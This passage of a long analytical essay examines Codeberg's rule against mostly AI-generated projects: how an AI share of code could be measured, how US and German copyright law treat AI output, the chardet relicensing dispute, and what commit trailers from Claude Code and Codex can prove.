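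Charging would be more difficult. Codeberg refuses payment for exceptions because it wants free software projects to have equal chances regardless of money. It also fears that selling private hosting could endanger its nonprofit status and hurt its community. The concern about nonprofit status might not apply to public, freely licensed AI projects, but the concern about equal chances clearly does, because a well-funded company could pay for its agents' builds and a student could not.

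The checkbox needs better wording. As マリウス describes it, the declaration covers any repository that contains generated code, so a large human-written project that accepted one generated patch would go in the same lower tier as fully generated projects. If more and more developers use AI, most projects might end up there. The form could instead ask whether the code is *mostly* generated. "Mostly" would still be vague, but the developer would be the one answering, and they know far more than a moderator about how the code was written.

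### The careful solo maintainer

マリウス writes everything by hand and still objects to Codeberg's idea of a real project, arguing that most free software developers work alone and that their "community" consists of people who request features or report bugs. マリウス has published small tools for decades, and none of them attracted a community in Codeberg's sense. If hand-written tools like these deserve hosting, a lack of contributors can't be the problem with generated ones.

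The argument is strongest when the solo developer uses AI carefully. Suppose one person maintains a backup program with a few hundred users. An agent types most of the new code, and the maintainer reads every change, tests it and answers bug reports. The program uses little storage, and a second developer was never likely to join. Codeberg's clause forbids this project once most of the code is generated, while SourceHut forbids the maintainer's way of working from the start. Rules on conduct would allow the project, which seems right, since it is hard to say whom the project harms. マリウス cites a similar view from Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, that an LLM is a useful tool and that maintainers should hold its output to the same standard as other code.

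Codeberg could reply that the maintainer might otherwise have joined an existing backup project, but this is equally true of people who write their own programs by hand, and Codeberg welcomes them. A better reply is that a forge can't easily distinguish careful maintainers from careless ones. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, targets carelessness directly in its own software projects by requiring contributors to understand the code they submit and to have a human write the comments and documentation. EFF's programmers can test contributors' understanding by asking questions about software they already know, whereas a Codeberg volunteer would first have to learn how the backup program works.

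The maintainer could also move the backup program to a private server, which would be less of a problem than for a large team. Maganti has run one for years and finds it fine for personal projects. But strangers would have to create another account and learn how the site works before reporting even a small bug. Most probably wouldn't bother, so the program would lose many of its bug reports.

### What quotas and declarations leave out

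Codeberg's concerns about licensing and trust don't depend on size, so a quota doesn't address them. A few hundred lines reproduced from a copyleft program take up only some kilobytes, but they create the same license problem in a tiny repository as in a huge one. A maintainer can spend an evening on a poor generated pull request that uses almost no server resources. Spam rules help when somebody sends fifty of them, but Codeberg also complains about well-meaning people who may each send only one.

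The notices that マリウス suggests would build more trust than quotas, because readers would know what they were getting and could check the code more carefully or choose another program. But if the uploader had no right to license the code, a notice would not make the license valid.

Declarations also depend on honesty, as SourceHut's ban does. More people would presumably tell the truth under the checkbox scheme, because they would lose only some storage and perhaps some reputation, whereas under a ban their project would lose its place on the site. If a declaration was false, a moderator would again have to prove that the repository contained generated code. It would also be fair to require evidence that the owner knew, since the penalty is a permanent ban and a maintainer can accept a generated patch without realizing it.

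| Position | What a moderator must prove | What a moderator can ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Codeberg's clause | AI tools wrote most of the project's code | Resource use and the owner's honesty |
| SourceHut's ban | Someone used AI for original content after the change, or the software facilitates AI use; for a suspension, also that the user lied | How much of the project AI wrote |
| Rules on conduct | The project uses too many resources, or its owner sends spam; with a checkbox, also that a declaration was false | Who wrote the code, unless there is a checkbox |

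Resource use is much easier to prove than authorship because a forge can check it in its own records. When somebody reports a project on Codeberg as AI-generated, a moderator should therefore look at its storage and CI/CD use first. If these are clearly excessive, the moderator can apply the older rules without deciding who wrote the code. If the project uses few resources, only the new clause can apply, and the moderator has to work out how to measure "mostly".

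## What "mostly" could measure

Ronacher's trouble with authorship percentages is partly that hardly anyone records who or what produced each line. But even a developer with a perfect record of every keystroke and prompt would have to decide what to count before giving a percentage, and Codeberg's clause does not specify this.

### One project, several percentages

Suppose a person writes a 12,000-line program by hand. An agent then replaces 5,000 of those lines with 5,000 new ones and adds another 8,000. The program now has 20,000 lines, 13,000 of them from the agent. Half of the agent's lines are automated tests, and the person wrote no tests. The agent made 100 of the program's 1,000 commits.

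| Measure | Calculation | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|
| Lines now in the repository | 13,000 of 20,000 | 65% |
| All lines ever written | 13,000 of 25,000 | 52% |
| Functional code, without tests and generated files | 6,500 of 13,500 | 48% |
| Commits | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| Design effort | No agreed unit | Unknown |

If "mostly" means more than half, the project breaks the rule when a moderator counts current lines or all lines ever written, but not when they count functional code or commits. Two of the results are very close to the limit. If 250 lines of functional code were credited to the wrong author, the AI-generated share of that code would be exactly 50% instead of 48%.

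The share of present lines fits the clause best, because the clause is about what a project consists of now. But line counts are a poor measure of work. An agent that writes a function in forty lines gets more credit than a person who writes it in fifteen. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

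Counting all lines ever written would suit Codeberg's guideline on projects with a significant pre-LLM history, because old work would still count after someone replaced it. But generated work would also still count. If a person discarded a generated 10,000-line prototype and rewrote it by hand at the same length, the project would measure as 50% generated, although none of the generated code remained.

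"Ever written" also has to mean "ever committed", since the history doesn't include abandoned drafts. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied almost 18,000 logged sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on public repositories, and found that only 59.4% of the agents' lines ended up in a commit. At that rate, the agent in the example would have produced about 22,000 lines for the 13,000 that were committed. Nobody has a similar figure for the person's discarded drafts.

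Commits are the easiest unit to count, and researchers use them to find AI code on a large scale. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) identified AI-authored commits from explicit signals in the commits' data, and confirmed them in 6,699 repositories. This method works well for finding projects that use AI, but it doesn't measure well how much they use it, because commits vary greatly in size and a developer can tell an agent to commit once a day or after every edit. It also misses agents' code that developers commit under their own names.

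*Between the Commits* (2026) suggests that counting commits can understate AI use. It calculated the share of AI-authored commits over the lifetime of 205 repositories in the SWE-chat dataset. The median was 0%, the maximum was 55.6%, and 57% of the repositories had no AI-authored commits, so a moderator who counted commits would have found no AI in most of them. Yet every repository had logged agent sessions, and in a later, larger version of the dataset, Baumann and colleagues found that agents wrote 55.3% of committed lines on average. Some of the gap reflects real differences in AI use, because the commit figure includes work from before logging began and many of the 205 repositories had only a few logged sessions.

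Design effort is the hardest to measure. A developer who chose the program's structure and rejected ten bad versions of a function might reasonably claim to have done most of the work, even if an agent typed every line. Baumann and colleagues examined Claude Code sessions and found that users interrupted the agent or objected to its work after about half of their prompts. Objections were about as common when the agent wrote nearly everything. They also measured how many characters users typed in prompts per committed line, but acknowledge that this leaves out time spent reading, reviewing and planning. Design effort fits the guideline about "heavy use of LLMs" better than it fits the clause, which is about who or what wrote the code.

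The choice of measure matters less for projects written almost entirely by AI or entirely by hand. Baumann and colleagues found that agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code in 41% of sessions and none of it in 25%. If all of a project's sessions are of one of these kinds, any count of lines gives the same verdict. But most projects combine many sessions, so the AI-written share can fall anywhere in between. Sessions in which agents wrote nearly all the code also rose from under 20% of the total in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. If that holds outside this group of early adopters, new projects will often be clear cases, while the AI-written share of older, hand-written projects will rise gradually through the range where the verdict is disputed.

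### How Git assigns a line to an author

Codeberg's repositories use Git, a program that records every version of a project's files. Its `git blame` command shows which commit last changed each line of a file and who made that commit. Starting from the newest version, Git compares each version of the file with the one before until it finds the commit where the line first appeared in its present form. Adding up the results for every file gives each author's share of the project's current lines.

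`git blame` credits each line to the last person or agent who edited it. If an agent writes a long line and a person corrects one letter, the person is credited with the whole line, whether or not that edit should count as authorship. Deleted and replaced lines don't appear, so `git blame` can produce the 65% in the example but not the 52%, which requires adding up the new lines in every commit. The command also shows names rather than tools, so a moderator must already know which commits contain the agent's work, for instance from commit trailers.

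Ordinary maintenance can change the result a great deal. Many developers use a formatter, a program that tidies spacing and line breaks without changing what the code does. If the person in the example runs one and it alters 4,000 of the agent's lines, the agent's share under `git blame` falls from 65% to 45%. If the agent instead runs it and alters 4,000 of the person's lines, the agent's share rises to 85%. Git can ignore changes in spacing and skip particular commits, but somebody first has to find the commits to skip. *Between the Commits* notes that reformatting causes the same problem for a common research method for tracing bugs, which relies on `git blame`.

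Moving code causes similar errors. Git follows a renamed file automatically, but by default it doesn't follow lines moved from one file to another. If an agent splits a long file into five smaller ones, Git can credit it with thousands of lines that a person wrote. Optional settings detect moved and copied blocks, but they ignore blocks with fewer than 20 letters and digits within a file, or fewer than 40 between files. Two moderators using different settings can get different percentages for the same repository. Codeberg could publish standard settings to make the results repeatable, but they could still be wrong.

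Developers also "squash" commits, combining a series into one before adding it to the main version. If someone squashes the agent's 100 commits in the example, the agent's share of commits falls from 10% to about 0.1%, while its share of lines stays the same. If the series contains work by both the agent and the person, the combined commit usually has only one author, who is credited with all the lines. If someone uploads a program without its earlier history, `git blame` credits all of it to the uploader.

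Many projects also include a copy of somebody else's library. Git can't detect where outside code came from, so it attributes the code to whoever committed it. The agent's share drops to 43% if the person adds a 10,000-line library and rises to 77% if the agent adds it. Neither of them wrote the library, so a fair count would leave it out.

### What counts as code

Anthropic can study its own code far more closely than a forge can study its users' code, yet it still has more than one figure for how much of it AI wrote. Anthropic attributes to Claude over 80% of the lines merged into its codebase as of May 2026, but its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. The lower figure is also conservative because the total includes automatically generated code that neither Claude nor a person wrote. The gap was wider in October 2025, when *Is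 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, put Claude's share at roughly 50% of merged lines, but closer to 90% of all useful code, including scripts that run only once. Redwood cautioned that the broader figure was hard to measure.

Tests, unlike most throwaway scripts, usually reach a forge, and it seems better to count them. They are programs, so the word "code" normally covers them, and running them uses the CI/CD time that Codeberg complains about. There is some case for leaving them out, because users never run them and agents can produce them in bulk. Including them makes the example 65% generated rather than 48%.

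Files from conventional code generators should not count as either human or AI work. These programs follow fixed rules to turn a short description, for example of a data format, into long files of code, so neither a person nor generative AI wrote the files line by line. If they were counted, a developer could lower the AI share by committing more of them.

Documentation counts only on the literal reading of the clause. Adding 15,000 lines of hand-written documentation to the example lowers the agent's share to 37% on that reading, but leaves it at 65% on Borisov's code-only reading.

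Translations can instead raise the figure. An interface with 500 phrases in 20 languages may need 10,000 lines of translation files. If an agent produced them and they count as code, its share of the example rises to 77%. But a translation file contains phrases for the program to display, not instructions, so it would be odd to call it code.

Configuration is less clear. A file that lists the commands for an automated build is close to a program, whereas a file that sets the colors of a website is not. A moderator could count only files in recognized programming languages, along with build scripts. That would be crude, but others could check the count by repeating it.

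### What counts as one project

Because the clause doesn't define "project", the result can depend on how the maintainer divides the code between repositories. If the maintainer in the example moves the 6,500 lines of tests into a second repository, the two together are still 65% generated, but the main repository falls to 48% and passes, while the second is 100% generated.

A sensible rule would treat everything that a maintainer develops and releases under one name as one project, so that people couldn't pass by splitting up their code. This works less well for a repository that holds twenty small hand-written tools and one large generated program. Users would see separate projects, but a moderator can't easily remove one program from a shared history. The moderator could ask the owner to move the generated program elsewhere before considering the whole repository.

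Forks raise another problem. A fork is a separate copy of a repository, which people use to prepare a contribution or to take the software in a new direction. Suppose somebody forks a hand-written program of 200,000 lines and has an agent add 20,000 more. Only 9% of the fork is generated, even though all of its owner's additions are. Judging only the additions would count this fork as mostly generated, but it would do the same to a fork made to prepare one small AI-written fix. The clause concerns what a project consists of, so the whole content is the better basis.

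This can be hard on someone who inherits generated code. A person who forks the 20,000-line example would have to replace 3,000 of the agent's lines by hand to reduce the agent's share to half. Codeberg gives no grace period for this.

A mirror has the same AI share as the project it copies. Codeberg's clause lacks SourceHut's exemption for copied content, so a mirror of a mostly AI-generated project breaks the rule even if all development happens on GitHub.

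### Records made while the code is written

Several tools now record information that Git leaves out. Git AI, an open-source extension to Git that is now part of OpenAI, relies on reports from the coding agents instead of inferring authorship from the code. After an agent edits a file or runs a command, Git AI compares the files with their previous state and marks the new lines as AI-written. It marks the developer's edits between agent runs as human. When the developer commits, Git AI attaches a note listing which lines came from which agent session, along with the agent, the model and the person involved.

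This fixes some of the problems with `git blame`. Running a formatter doesn't relabel AI lines as human, and the labels survive when a developer squashes commits on their own computer. Squashing through a forge's website needs extra setup, however, and Git AI loses track of renamed files, which ordinary Git follows. It also credits an agent with files the agent makes by running a conventional generator. A script for updating a database would count as the agent's, for example, although the developer could have run the same command and got the same file.

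The records can also miss AI code. According to Git AI's *Changelog*, changes to Copilot, Codex and the AI code editor Cursor each left some AI edits untracked, without warning, until an update fixed the problem. When a developer pastes code from a chatbot's website, no agent is involved that could report it, so the code would probably pass as human-written. A Git AI record is therefore better evidence that AI wrote the marked lines than that a person wrote the rest.

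Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a proposed common format for such records. The January 2026 draft labels ranges of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown. "Mixed" covers AI code that a person edited and human code that an AI edited. This is more accurate than sorting every line into one of two groups, but it doesn't produce a single percentage. If the person in the example had edited 4,000 of the agent's 13,000 lines, the program would be 45% AI, 20% mixed and 35% human. Whether it was "mostly" AI-generated would depend on how Codeberg counted the mixed lines.

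The format also relies on `git blame` to find the commit that last changed a line, and then on the record for that commit. A reformatting commit can therefore lead to the wrong record unless the tool also uses the format's optional fingerprints, which can identify a block of code after it moves. Cursor lets the makers of each tool decide how to store records and handle rewritten histories. It also says the format is not meant to address copyright, so the records would not settle the clause's concern about licensing.

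Other tools address tampering. For example, agentdiff digitally signs its line-by-line records. A signature can show which key signed a record and whether the record has changed since, but not whether the developer recorded every use of AI.

All of these tools must be running while the code is written, so they can't reconstruct the origin of older code. The developer also decides whether to install them and whether to publish the results. On Codeberg, the maintainer of the 65% project has a good reason to do neither, because the project could lose its hosting if an accurate record were published. Someone whose project is 20% generated has more to gain, since a record could help if another user reported the project. Public records of this kind are still uncommon. Baumann and colleagues searched GitHub for repositories that publish logs from a similar tool, Entire, and by September 2026 their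 dataset covered only 707.

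## Whether human review or editing changes who wrote the code

Even a complete record of who or what typed each line would not fully settle who wrote the code. Suppose the record shows that an agent typed 95% of the careful solo maintainer's backup program. The maintainer accepts the figure but says the code is theirs because they planned every feature, read every line and sent back whatever was wrong. Whether Codeberg should accept that argument depends on what "written by" means.

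### Two readings of "written by"

On one reading, whoever or whatever produced the text wrote it. Borisov takes the clause this way because it has no exception for reviewed code. This reading also fits ordinary usage, since a magazine editor who asks for three new drafts of an article and approves the last one has not written the article. The guidelines support it too, because their least welcome group includes projects that people write and maintain with heavy use of LLMs, however closely those people supervise the tool.

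The other reading treats the tool as the author of code only if nobody supervised it properly. This reading rests mainly on a passage where Codeberg complains that experienced developers' projects have become hard to distinguish from projects generated "without any meaningful human oversight and input". The announcement also describes the change as a ban on "vibe-coded projects", as the ballot did. But the passage on oversight is about declining trust and does not define what the rule covers. It also doesn't cover the disputed case, in which an experienced developer carefully oversees generated code.

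The first reading fits the wording better. The second fits the ballot's title, and some members may have voted with that reading in mind. The clause gives its own reasons, so a fair way to choose between the readings is by how well each serves those reasons.

The maintainer specifies the program in prompts and design documents, selects among the agent's proposals, reviews the code by reading and testing it, and sometimes edits it by hand. Only editing puts the maintainer's own text into the files. If the maintainer finds a bug and tells the agent to fix it, the agent writes the correction, so even a heavily revised program may contain no hand-typed lines.

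### What counts as human work in US copyright law

The clause's first reason is unclear copyright status, which depends on how much human creative work the code contains. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) addresses each of the maintainer's activities, but most of its examples are pictures. The Office decides which works to register, but courts can overrule it.

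The US Copyright Office concluded that, with current technology, prompts alone do not make the user the author of the output. A prompt conveys ideas, which copyright does not protect, and the system determines how they are expressed. As an example, the Office prompted Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading a newspaper. The picture left out the detailed woodwork described in the prompt and included details the prompt hadn't specified, such as the cat's breed and pose and a human hand holding the newspaper. Running the same prompt again produced a very different picture.

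Revising a prompt many times does not make someone the author of the output, because copyright protects original expression, not effort. The US Copyright Office compares it to rolling dice again. The Office also rejects "authorship by adoption", the theory that people become authors by accepting a result they like.

The U.S. Copyright Office recognizes human authorship in three situations, which it judges case by case without setting a percentage. If a person gives the system their own work and it remains perceptible in the output, they keep the copyright in that part. Copyright can also protect a creative selection or arrangement of many generated pieces, as it did for a comic book whose author combined generated images with her own text. Finally, it can protect creative changes to generated material, but only the changes themselves.

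By this logic, the backup program's maintainer doesn't become the code's author by reading, testing or approving it, however thoroughly. Copyright might protect the way dozens of generated modules fit together if the maintainer designed it, and would probably protect substantial changes written by hand. It is less clear whether writing a very exact specification makes someone the author of the resulting code. In older cases about people who hired others to carry out their ideas, courts accepted the person giving instructions as the author if the rest was mechanical transcription. A developer who dictates a function almost line by line comes close to meeting that condition, while one who asks for "an export function with tests" does not.

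*Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the best-known American case, settles less than people often assume. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture and named his "Creativity Machine" as its only author. The D.C. Circuit held that an author must be human, partly because the copyright statute refers to authors' lifespans, heirs and signatures. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, which leaves the appeals court's decision standing, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026).

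But Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine made the picture autonomously. He argued too late that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, so the court did not consider the point. It also set aside disagreements over how much AI involvement is too much, and said that people can hold copyright in works they make with AI's help. The decision rules out Claude as the author of a program but leaves open whether the person supervising Claude can be the author.

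Jason Allen's copyright case involves work closer to edited code. Allen generated images with Midjourney and picked a favorite. According to the U.S. Copyright Office (2026), he then "modestly revised" it with Photoshop and software that enlarges images. The Office refused to register the result, and Allen sued. The case was undecided in July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

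### German and European law

German law matters more to Codeberg, which is based in Berlin. Germany's copyright act (*Urheberrechtsgesetz*, or UrhG) has a special provision for software, § 69a. The Bundestag bill that introduced it protects programs that are individual works resulting from their author's own intellectual creation. The underlying EU law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/24/EC* (2009), defines the author as the natural person or group of people who created the program. It lets member states treat a company as the author, but has no such option for a machine.

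Section 69a also covers design material, so German law may protect a detailed technical design that the maintainer writes by hand. That protection would not automatically extend to code an agent produces from the design, because the section excludes the ideas and principles behind a program.

A Munich court has applied the requirement of intellectual creation to AI output, although in a case about logos. In AG München's *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026), a man sued an acquaintance for copying three logos he had made with generative AI, and compared his repeated prompting to a sculptor's work on a block of stone. The court held that a user can gain copyright through prompting or later changes only if their creative input dominates the result so strongly that the whole can count as their own original creation.

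None of the logos qualified. One prompt was 1,700 characters long, but it was mostly general and left the creative decisions to the AI. The court considered it no different from a written order to a human designer. For another logo, the man chose one of four proposals and then asked for a series of changes. The court dismissed corrections of the AI's obvious mistakes as craft work that did not reflect his personality.

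The ruling comes from a local court and applies the general rules on works, not § 69a. But both rest on the idea of an author's own intellectual creation, so the reasoning probably carries over to software. If it does, it weakens reviewers' claim to authorship, because much of code review consists of finding mistakes and having them fixed, and a fix that the error more or less dictates leaves little room for creative choice. The maintainer's hand edits would face the same limit, since a hundred necessary one-line repairs might add no protected expression.

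Other countries may reach different results. The U.S. Copyright Office describes a 2023 decision in which the Beijing Internet Court recognized a user as the author of an AI image after more than 150 prompts and later adjustments. British law protects some computer-generated works that have no human author. A program on Codeberg could therefore be copyrighted in one country and not in another, so "unclear copyright status" is a fair description.

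This reason better supports the first reading of "written by". Review may make the maintainer responsible for the code in every practical sense without making them its legal author.

### Code without an owner and code with the wrong one

Codeberg's clause puts both missing copyright and infringement under "unclear copyright status", although they have different consequences. Anybody may use generated code that has no copyright, but if the code reproduces somebody's protected code, that person may be able to stop others from using it. In *Common legal questions around LLMs?*, a discussion about a policy for the Haskell compiler GHC, a participant lists the two as separate questions for a lawyer.

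A lack of copyright does little harm to a permissively licensed program, because the license already allows almost everything. It matters more under a copyleft license, whose conditions depend on copyright. A company could use the unprotected parts in a closed product without following those conditions. The license would still cover the human-written parts, but both the company and the maintainer might struggle to identify them.

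The AI companies' terms of service don't solve either problem. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, reviewed such terms in August 2026 for draft guidance. It found no restrictions on generated code in the public terms for Claude Code and the Codex command-line tool, and under OpenAI's terms, users own the output. This keeps OpenAI and Anthropic from claiming the code later. But a contract between a company and its customer cannot create copyright where none exists by law or give away a third party's rights.

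Review also does little to prevent infringement. A maintainer reading a generated function can see whether it works, but will recognize it as somebody else's only if they know the original. Comparison software has a similar limit, because someone must first decide which programs to compare.

### The chardet dispute

The 2026 argument over chardet shows that the licensing worry can arise even when a project has a known and careful maintainer. Chardet is a Python library that guesses a text's character encoding. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 under the LGPL, a copyleft license, and Dan Blanchard has made every release since 2012. Blanchard had long wanted a more permissive license, partly so that Python's standard library could include chardet. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) reports that Blanchard wrote in 2021 that the code's origins made a license change impossible.

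In March 2026 Blanchard released version 7.0.0 under the permissive MIT license, calling it a complete rewrite. Claude had written the code. Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to change the license, because modified LGPL code must stay under the LGPL. Pilgrim also argued that this was not a "clean room" rewrite, because the people behind it knew the original well.

In a clean-room rewrite, one team studies the old program and describes what it does, and a second team that has never seen the old code writes a new program from the description. Compaq copied IBM's BIOS this way in 1982. Blanchard admitted that no such separation existed, but said that separation is only a means of ensuring that the new code is independent, and that he could show this directly. Willison (2026) reports in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation of code?* that Blanchard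 used a plagiarism checker, JPlag, which found at most 1.29% similarity between version 7.0.0 and the previous release, compared with 80–93% for other releases.

Blanchard also says he wrote up the requirements and design, started from an empty repository and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code. He did not write the code by hand, but says he reviewed, tested and reworked every piece of it with Claude.

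The similarity figures are strong evidence against line-by-line copying, but the new version could still derive from the old one. Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into Lisp would also look very different, yet most people would consider it derived from the original. Willison found that Claude had looked at one file from the old code, a list of character sets and their properties, and thinks Anthropic very likely trained Claude on chardet as well. He still leans towards accepting the rewrite but finds both sides credible.

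Richard Fontana, a co-author of the LGPL's third version, sided more firmly with Blanchard later that month. He saw no basis for requiring the LGPL, because nobody had identified protected material from earlier versions in the new one. This seems the better argument on the evidence so far. Blanchard's knowledge of the old code shows that he had the opportunity to copy it, but Pilgrim would still need to identify something copied into the new version. Fontana added that he probably would not have chosen the MIT license himself.

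Winning this argument would not give Blanchard copyright in the new code. If the U.S. Copyright Office's approach applies, large parts of version 7.0.0 may have no copyright owner, and the MIT license would cover little. Blanchard may not mind, since he wanted fewer restrictions, but this would be a problem for a maintainer who moved a project to a copyleft license the same way.

Blanchard's close involvement did not answer Pilgrim's complaint and was part of the reason for it. More than a decade of work on chardet made him an excellent reviewer, but it also made independence harder to show. Codeberg's rule would handle the case poorly too. Read literally, the clause would bar version 7.0.0 because Claude wrote it, but the guidelines suggest that a project with a long history from before LLMs is unlikely to be barred. The license dispute arose from that same history.

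### Review as protection against harmful code

The clause's second reason is that generated projects have few safeguards against harmful code. This gives the maintainer a much better case, because careful review is a safeguard and benefits users even if the reviewer can't claim authorship.

Codeberg's announcement does not discuss harmful code. Even a high rate of flaws in generated code would not justify the rule by itself. It is more useful to compare reviewed generated code with the code that Codeberg still accepts, including unreviewed generated code in projects that are mostly human work.

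An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the 20,000-line program that is 65% generated has two serious flaws per thousand lines of generated code and one per thousand lines of hand-written code before review, or 33 in total. If the maintainer's review removes half of the flaws in the generated code, 20 remain. A second program of the same size, 40% generated and never reviewed, would have 28 flaws at the same rates. The clause would forbid the first program and allow the second, although the first is safer. At these rates, the first program becomes safer once review removes about a fifth of the flaws in its generated code.

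Reviews vary in thoroughness. Someone who skims 8,000 new lines may catch very little, and tests written by the agent that wrote the code may repeat the same misunderstanding of the task. Demirer and colleagues found that human review has also become a bottleneck on GitHub, and that delay tempts people to skip it. A maintainer's statement that they reviewed the code should therefore carry less weight than a record of specific problems they found and fixed.

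The users in Baumann and colleagues' study kept objecting even when the agent wrote nearly all the code. Their objections were not necessarily good reviews, but they are evidence against assuming that mostly generated code is unsupervised.

Requiring owners to review their own code will not stop those who intend to distribute malware, and they can write the harmful part by hand. Codeberg's older rule against harmful content, which the clause cites, already applies to such projects regardless of how much of their code is generated.

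### Whether the reasons support "mostly"

The risk of infringement would justify limiting any use of generated code, since one copied function can infringe. The risk of harmful code supports limiting unreviewed use. A lack of copyright matters mainly for copyleft projects, since Codeberg accepts public-domain work.

The Munich court's test comes closest to "mostly" because it depends on whether human creativity dominates the result. But it measures creative influence, not lines of code. A person could type 60% of a program as routine code with hardly any creative choice, or shape a mostly generated program through its structure and a few original parts.

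The legal and security risks grow with the amount of generated code, but "mostly" limits its share. This weakens any argument by Codeberg that the rule at least catches the worst cases. A 200,000-line program that is 30% generated passes with 60,000 generated lines, while a short script that Claude wrote from start to finish fails.

"Mostly" makes more sense as a compromise that lets Codeberg express its preference for human work without driving out every developer who uses AI for some tasks. The clause's two reasons explain why Codeberg distrusts generated code, but the threshold has to be justified as a compromise.

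The most defensible approach for a moderator is to count code as human-written if a person has substantially rewritten it, and as AI-generated if a person has only specified, tested or approved it. If a project breaks the rule, good review should still weigh against removing it. The backup program is 95% generated, so it breaks the rule. But its maintainer reads every change and it uses little storage, so Codeberg would gain little by removing it.

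## What traces of Claude Code and Codex can prove

The 95% figure for the backup program came from an imagined record of who or what typed each line. Few real projects have such a record, so a moderator has to look for traces, meaning signs of AI use outside the code's own wording. A trace can be a line in a commit message, a settings file for an agent or a sentence in the README. Traces are good evidence that somebody used AI, but much weaker evidence that AI wrote most of the project, which is the test in Codeberg's clause.

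### What each tool adds by default

When Claude Code makes a commit, it adds a trailer, a labeled line at the end of the commit message. According to Anthropic in June 2026, the default trailer is a "Co-Authored-By" line with the Claude model's name and an Anthropic email address. The developer remains the commit's main author. Pull requests get a line stating that Claude Code generated them. Commits made through the web version or the Remote Control feature also include a link to the session.

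Whether Codex adds a similar co-author trailer by default is less clear. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* said the trailer required a feature that the page listed as off. The trailer's entry in OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* uses the phrase "automatic attribution" and omits this requirement. That may be why Vaughan (2026), who runs a site about Codex, reports that Codex has added the trailer by default since February.

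OpenAI's list of defaults is the better source, and two users' observations are consistent with it. Tietze (2026), in *Identify Codex CLI Git Commits for an Audit Trail*, writes that Codex normally commits under the developer's own name. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Does OpenAI Codex add any default commit-level metadata in Git workflows?*, a researcher reported finding no mark on the Codex commits in a dataset. By September the setting was missing from *示例配置*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's sample configuration page, so the current default is uncertain.

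Codex is easier to spot in pull requests than in commits. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, searched GitHub in October 2025 and found about 2.7 million matches for Claude's usual email address in commits, but only 305 for Codex's. They also found about 2.1 million matches for Codex's naming pattern for branches (separate lines of development) and 2.3 million for its pull request label. These counts are rough, but the difference in commits is very large. People who work alone often commit directly, without pull requests, so their use of Codex may leave no visible trace. Codeberg's clause names both Claude and Codex, but a moderator who searches commit messages will find far more users of Claude Code.

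Traces can also be missing for other reasons, or somebody may have removed them, so a project without any is not necessarily hand-written.

### How reliably traces reveal an agent

In *Agentic Much?* (2026), the same researchers used traces to estimate how many GitHub projects use agents. They examined 128,018 projects with at least 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and ten stars (bookmarks from other users). Their software compared each project's files, commits and pull requests with a list of almost 200 known traces from 63 agents. By 21 February 2026, 22% of the projects had at least one trace. The researchers estimated that up to 29% used agents, allowing for users who leave no trace.

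They then checked about 400 flagged items of each kind by hand. Among the commits, 2% were clear mistakes and another 5% were borderline. One of the 398 pull requests was a mistake. None of the files were mistakes, but 15 were borderline, mostly because they held instructions for reviewing code instead of writing it.

This is very good accuracy for detecting whether an agent took part at all. But the samples came only from projects with both agent files and agent commits, where any single trace is likely to be genuine. A lone file in an otherwise unmarked project could be less reliable. The checks also covered only what the software had flagged, so they don't show how many agent users it missed.

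A follow-up, *Agentic Very Much!* (2026), applied the method to 12,794 projects created after August 2025 and found traces in 72% of them. Its requirement of 100 commits within a few months may favor projects that use agents, and Codeberg's users may use less AI than GitHub's. Still, if the rate on Codeberg is close to this, traces are too common in active young projects to be grounds for suspicion.

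Far fewer projects had traces on most of their commits. In the first study, Robbes and colleagues found that AI-assisted commits were the majority in 5.25% of the 8,812 projects with both agent files and agent commits. They counted only commits made since a project's first trace, so the 5.25% could include a program with ten years of earlier hand-written code. Among the newer projects, the median share of AI-assisted commits was close to 30%, and the top quarter had shares of around 75% or more. A moderator who finds a trace in a new project therefore knows little about how much of it AI wrote.

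Other researchers identify agents by their habits. The AIDev dataset, which Robbes and colleagues cite, collects pull requests from five agents, including Codex and Claude Code, and shows a sharp rise in their number. Ghaleb's program AgenTag tries to identify which agent wrote a pull request. According to Vaughan (2026), it analyzed 33,580 pull requests from the same five agents and 6,618 from people. Its weighted F1 score was 0.96, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines how often a program's identifications are right with how many cases it misses.

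The score is less impressive for Codeberg's purposes. Codex wrote 65% of the agents' pull requests and Claude Code 1.4%, or about 470, so a weighted average barely reflects the results for Claude Code. The pull requests' titles and descriptions were also more informative than their code. An AI-written description doesn't prove that AI wrote the change, because a developer can write code by hand and have a tool summarize it. The same problem applies to the long commit messages that Vaughan calls the strongest sign of Codex, and many careful people write long messages themselves.

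### Trailers and agent accounts

A Claude trailer is reliable evidence that Claude took part in a commit, but it doesn't show how many of its lines Claude wrote. If a developer writes a 200-line function, asks Claude to fix one line and lets Claude make the commit, the trailer will look the same as on a commit that Claude wrote entirely.

Some trailers may reflect only autocomplete, which Codeberg accepts. Vaughan (2026) reports in *The Invisible Agent Problem* that Microsoft's code editor VS Code gained a setting in February 2026 that adds a co-author trailer to commits with AI-generated code. The setting is off by default, but its broadest mode includes autocomplete, so a developer who chose that mode could end up with a trailer on nearly every commit.

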